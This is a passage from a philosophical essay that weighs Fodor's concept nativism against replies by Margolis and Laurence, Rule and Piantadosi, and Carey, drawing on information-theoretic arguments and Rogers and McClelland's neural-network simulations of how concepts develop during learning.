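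Margolis and Laurence answer that Fodor needs to show that nobody ever learns a concept this way, which odd cases can't do. Ordinarily, the child gets accurate information about zebras from zebras, through processes whose function is to collect it. This seems a good answer, although a nativist can still point out that their account relies on an unlearned tendency to look for essences.

Convergence supports only part of the account. Networks with different starting weights can pick up which features go together, as the child does in the first step. But similarity scores don't show whether a network would change its classification if given evidence that the zebra was a painted horse. And if people with quite different beliefs about zebras can share the concept, two networks might share it without having similar representations.

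### How much of a concept is already there

Rule and Piantadosi's case against radical nativism relies on the idea that the mind is a computer. They argue that human minds can in principle carry out any computation that a universal Turing machine can. If concepts are computations, no new concept could increase what such a mind can express. Rule and Piantadosi therefore accept Fodor's claim that learning doesn't enlarge the range of possible concepts, but on their view the claim is irrelevant to whether people learn. Margolis and Laurence think new primitive concepts do enlarge the range.

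In practice, memory is limited, and learning can let a mind form concepts it couldn't form directly. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at a time. It can't directly form a concept that needs six. But if it first groups the six symbols into two sets of three and gives each set its own symbol, it needs to combine only those two new symbols.

Rule and Piantadosi also argue that even if concepts aren't made of other concepts, they must be made of simpler computations, much as a letter on a computer is made of bits. They concede that this doesn't answer Fodor's later argument that nobody can learn even complex concepts. For that they rely on the idea that having a concept is a matter of degree:

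degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) is how much of it the learner still has to get from the environment. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, nearly all of that has to come from the typist. With an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to press the buttons in the right order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits. With a button for each of the roughly 4,850 sentences, it takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but that figure comes from natural logarithms, so it isn't in bits.) The program with sentence buttons therefore has about 91% of the information in the text built in.

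A program that displays the whole book at one click is like the jukebox. This suggests that we can tell triggering from learning by how much information the environment has to supply. A network's random starting weights contain almost no information about thunder, and computation can't create any, so most of what a trained network represents about thunder must come from its data, with some help from its architecture and learning rule.

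A nativist could object that a brute process might also take in a lot of information. Rule and Piantadosi reply that Bayesian models already explain how evidence rationally changes which hypotheses a learner is likely to select, and therefore how strongly the learner possesses the corresponding concepts. This reply is convincing for Bayesian learners, but how well it applies to networks depends on how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference.

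The philosopher Georges Rey gave the psychologist Susan Carey a more basic reply. On his reading of Fodor, people already possess every concept they could build from their primitives, and experience only makes some of these available for use. Carey answered that this makes possession "unproblematic, but empty", because even the most extreme anti-nativist agrees that people are born with the potential to have the concepts they later have. She seems right, because we can't use a claim that is true of every possible learner to determine whether a particular one learned anything.

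### The outcome and the process

NETtalk is a single network and ZEBRA is an imagined case, so a critic might suspect that such results depend on luck or a convenient choice of example. Convergence between networks with different starting weights shows that some outcomes are reliable. Experiments that also change the data can show that these outcomes depend on evidence.

But agreement between networks doesn't show how they came to agree. Two networks agree perfectly if one is a copy of the other, although only the original learned anything. Fodor told the symposium that by concepts he meant "what the child converges on", and that he didn't much care how the child got there. Convergence may be a good way to identify concepts, but it can't show whether the child learned them.

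Researchers have to follow a learner through training to find out whether its concepts were learned or triggered. At the symposium, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network that learned facts about eight living things, such as that a canary can sing and that a pine can grow. It predicted each item's properties and adjusted its weights whenever it was wrong. At first, it represented all eight items in nearly the same way. Its representations of the animals and plants separated first, then those of the birds and fish, and finally those of the canary and robin.

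Rogers explained this order by how properties occur together. Many properties distinguish animals from plants, so correcting the network's errors about them separates the two groups early in training. Once the groups are separate, learning that a canary can move helps the network predict that a robin can, without making it predict the same of a pine. This explains how experience produced each distinction, which comparing finished networks could not do.

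In another simulation, the network learned about four sets of eight items. The sets had no properties in common, but the items were related to one another in the same way in every set. The network learned similar representations for items that had the same role in different sets, even though nothing in the input or output marked those items as similar.

Rogers acknowledged that the result depended on what he called innate starting parameters, including the architecture, the learning mechanism, the similar starting representations, and the similarities the network could detect from the beginning. He said one could think of these similarities as "proto-concepts". His account explains how new distinctions develop from them, but not how many a child has at birth.
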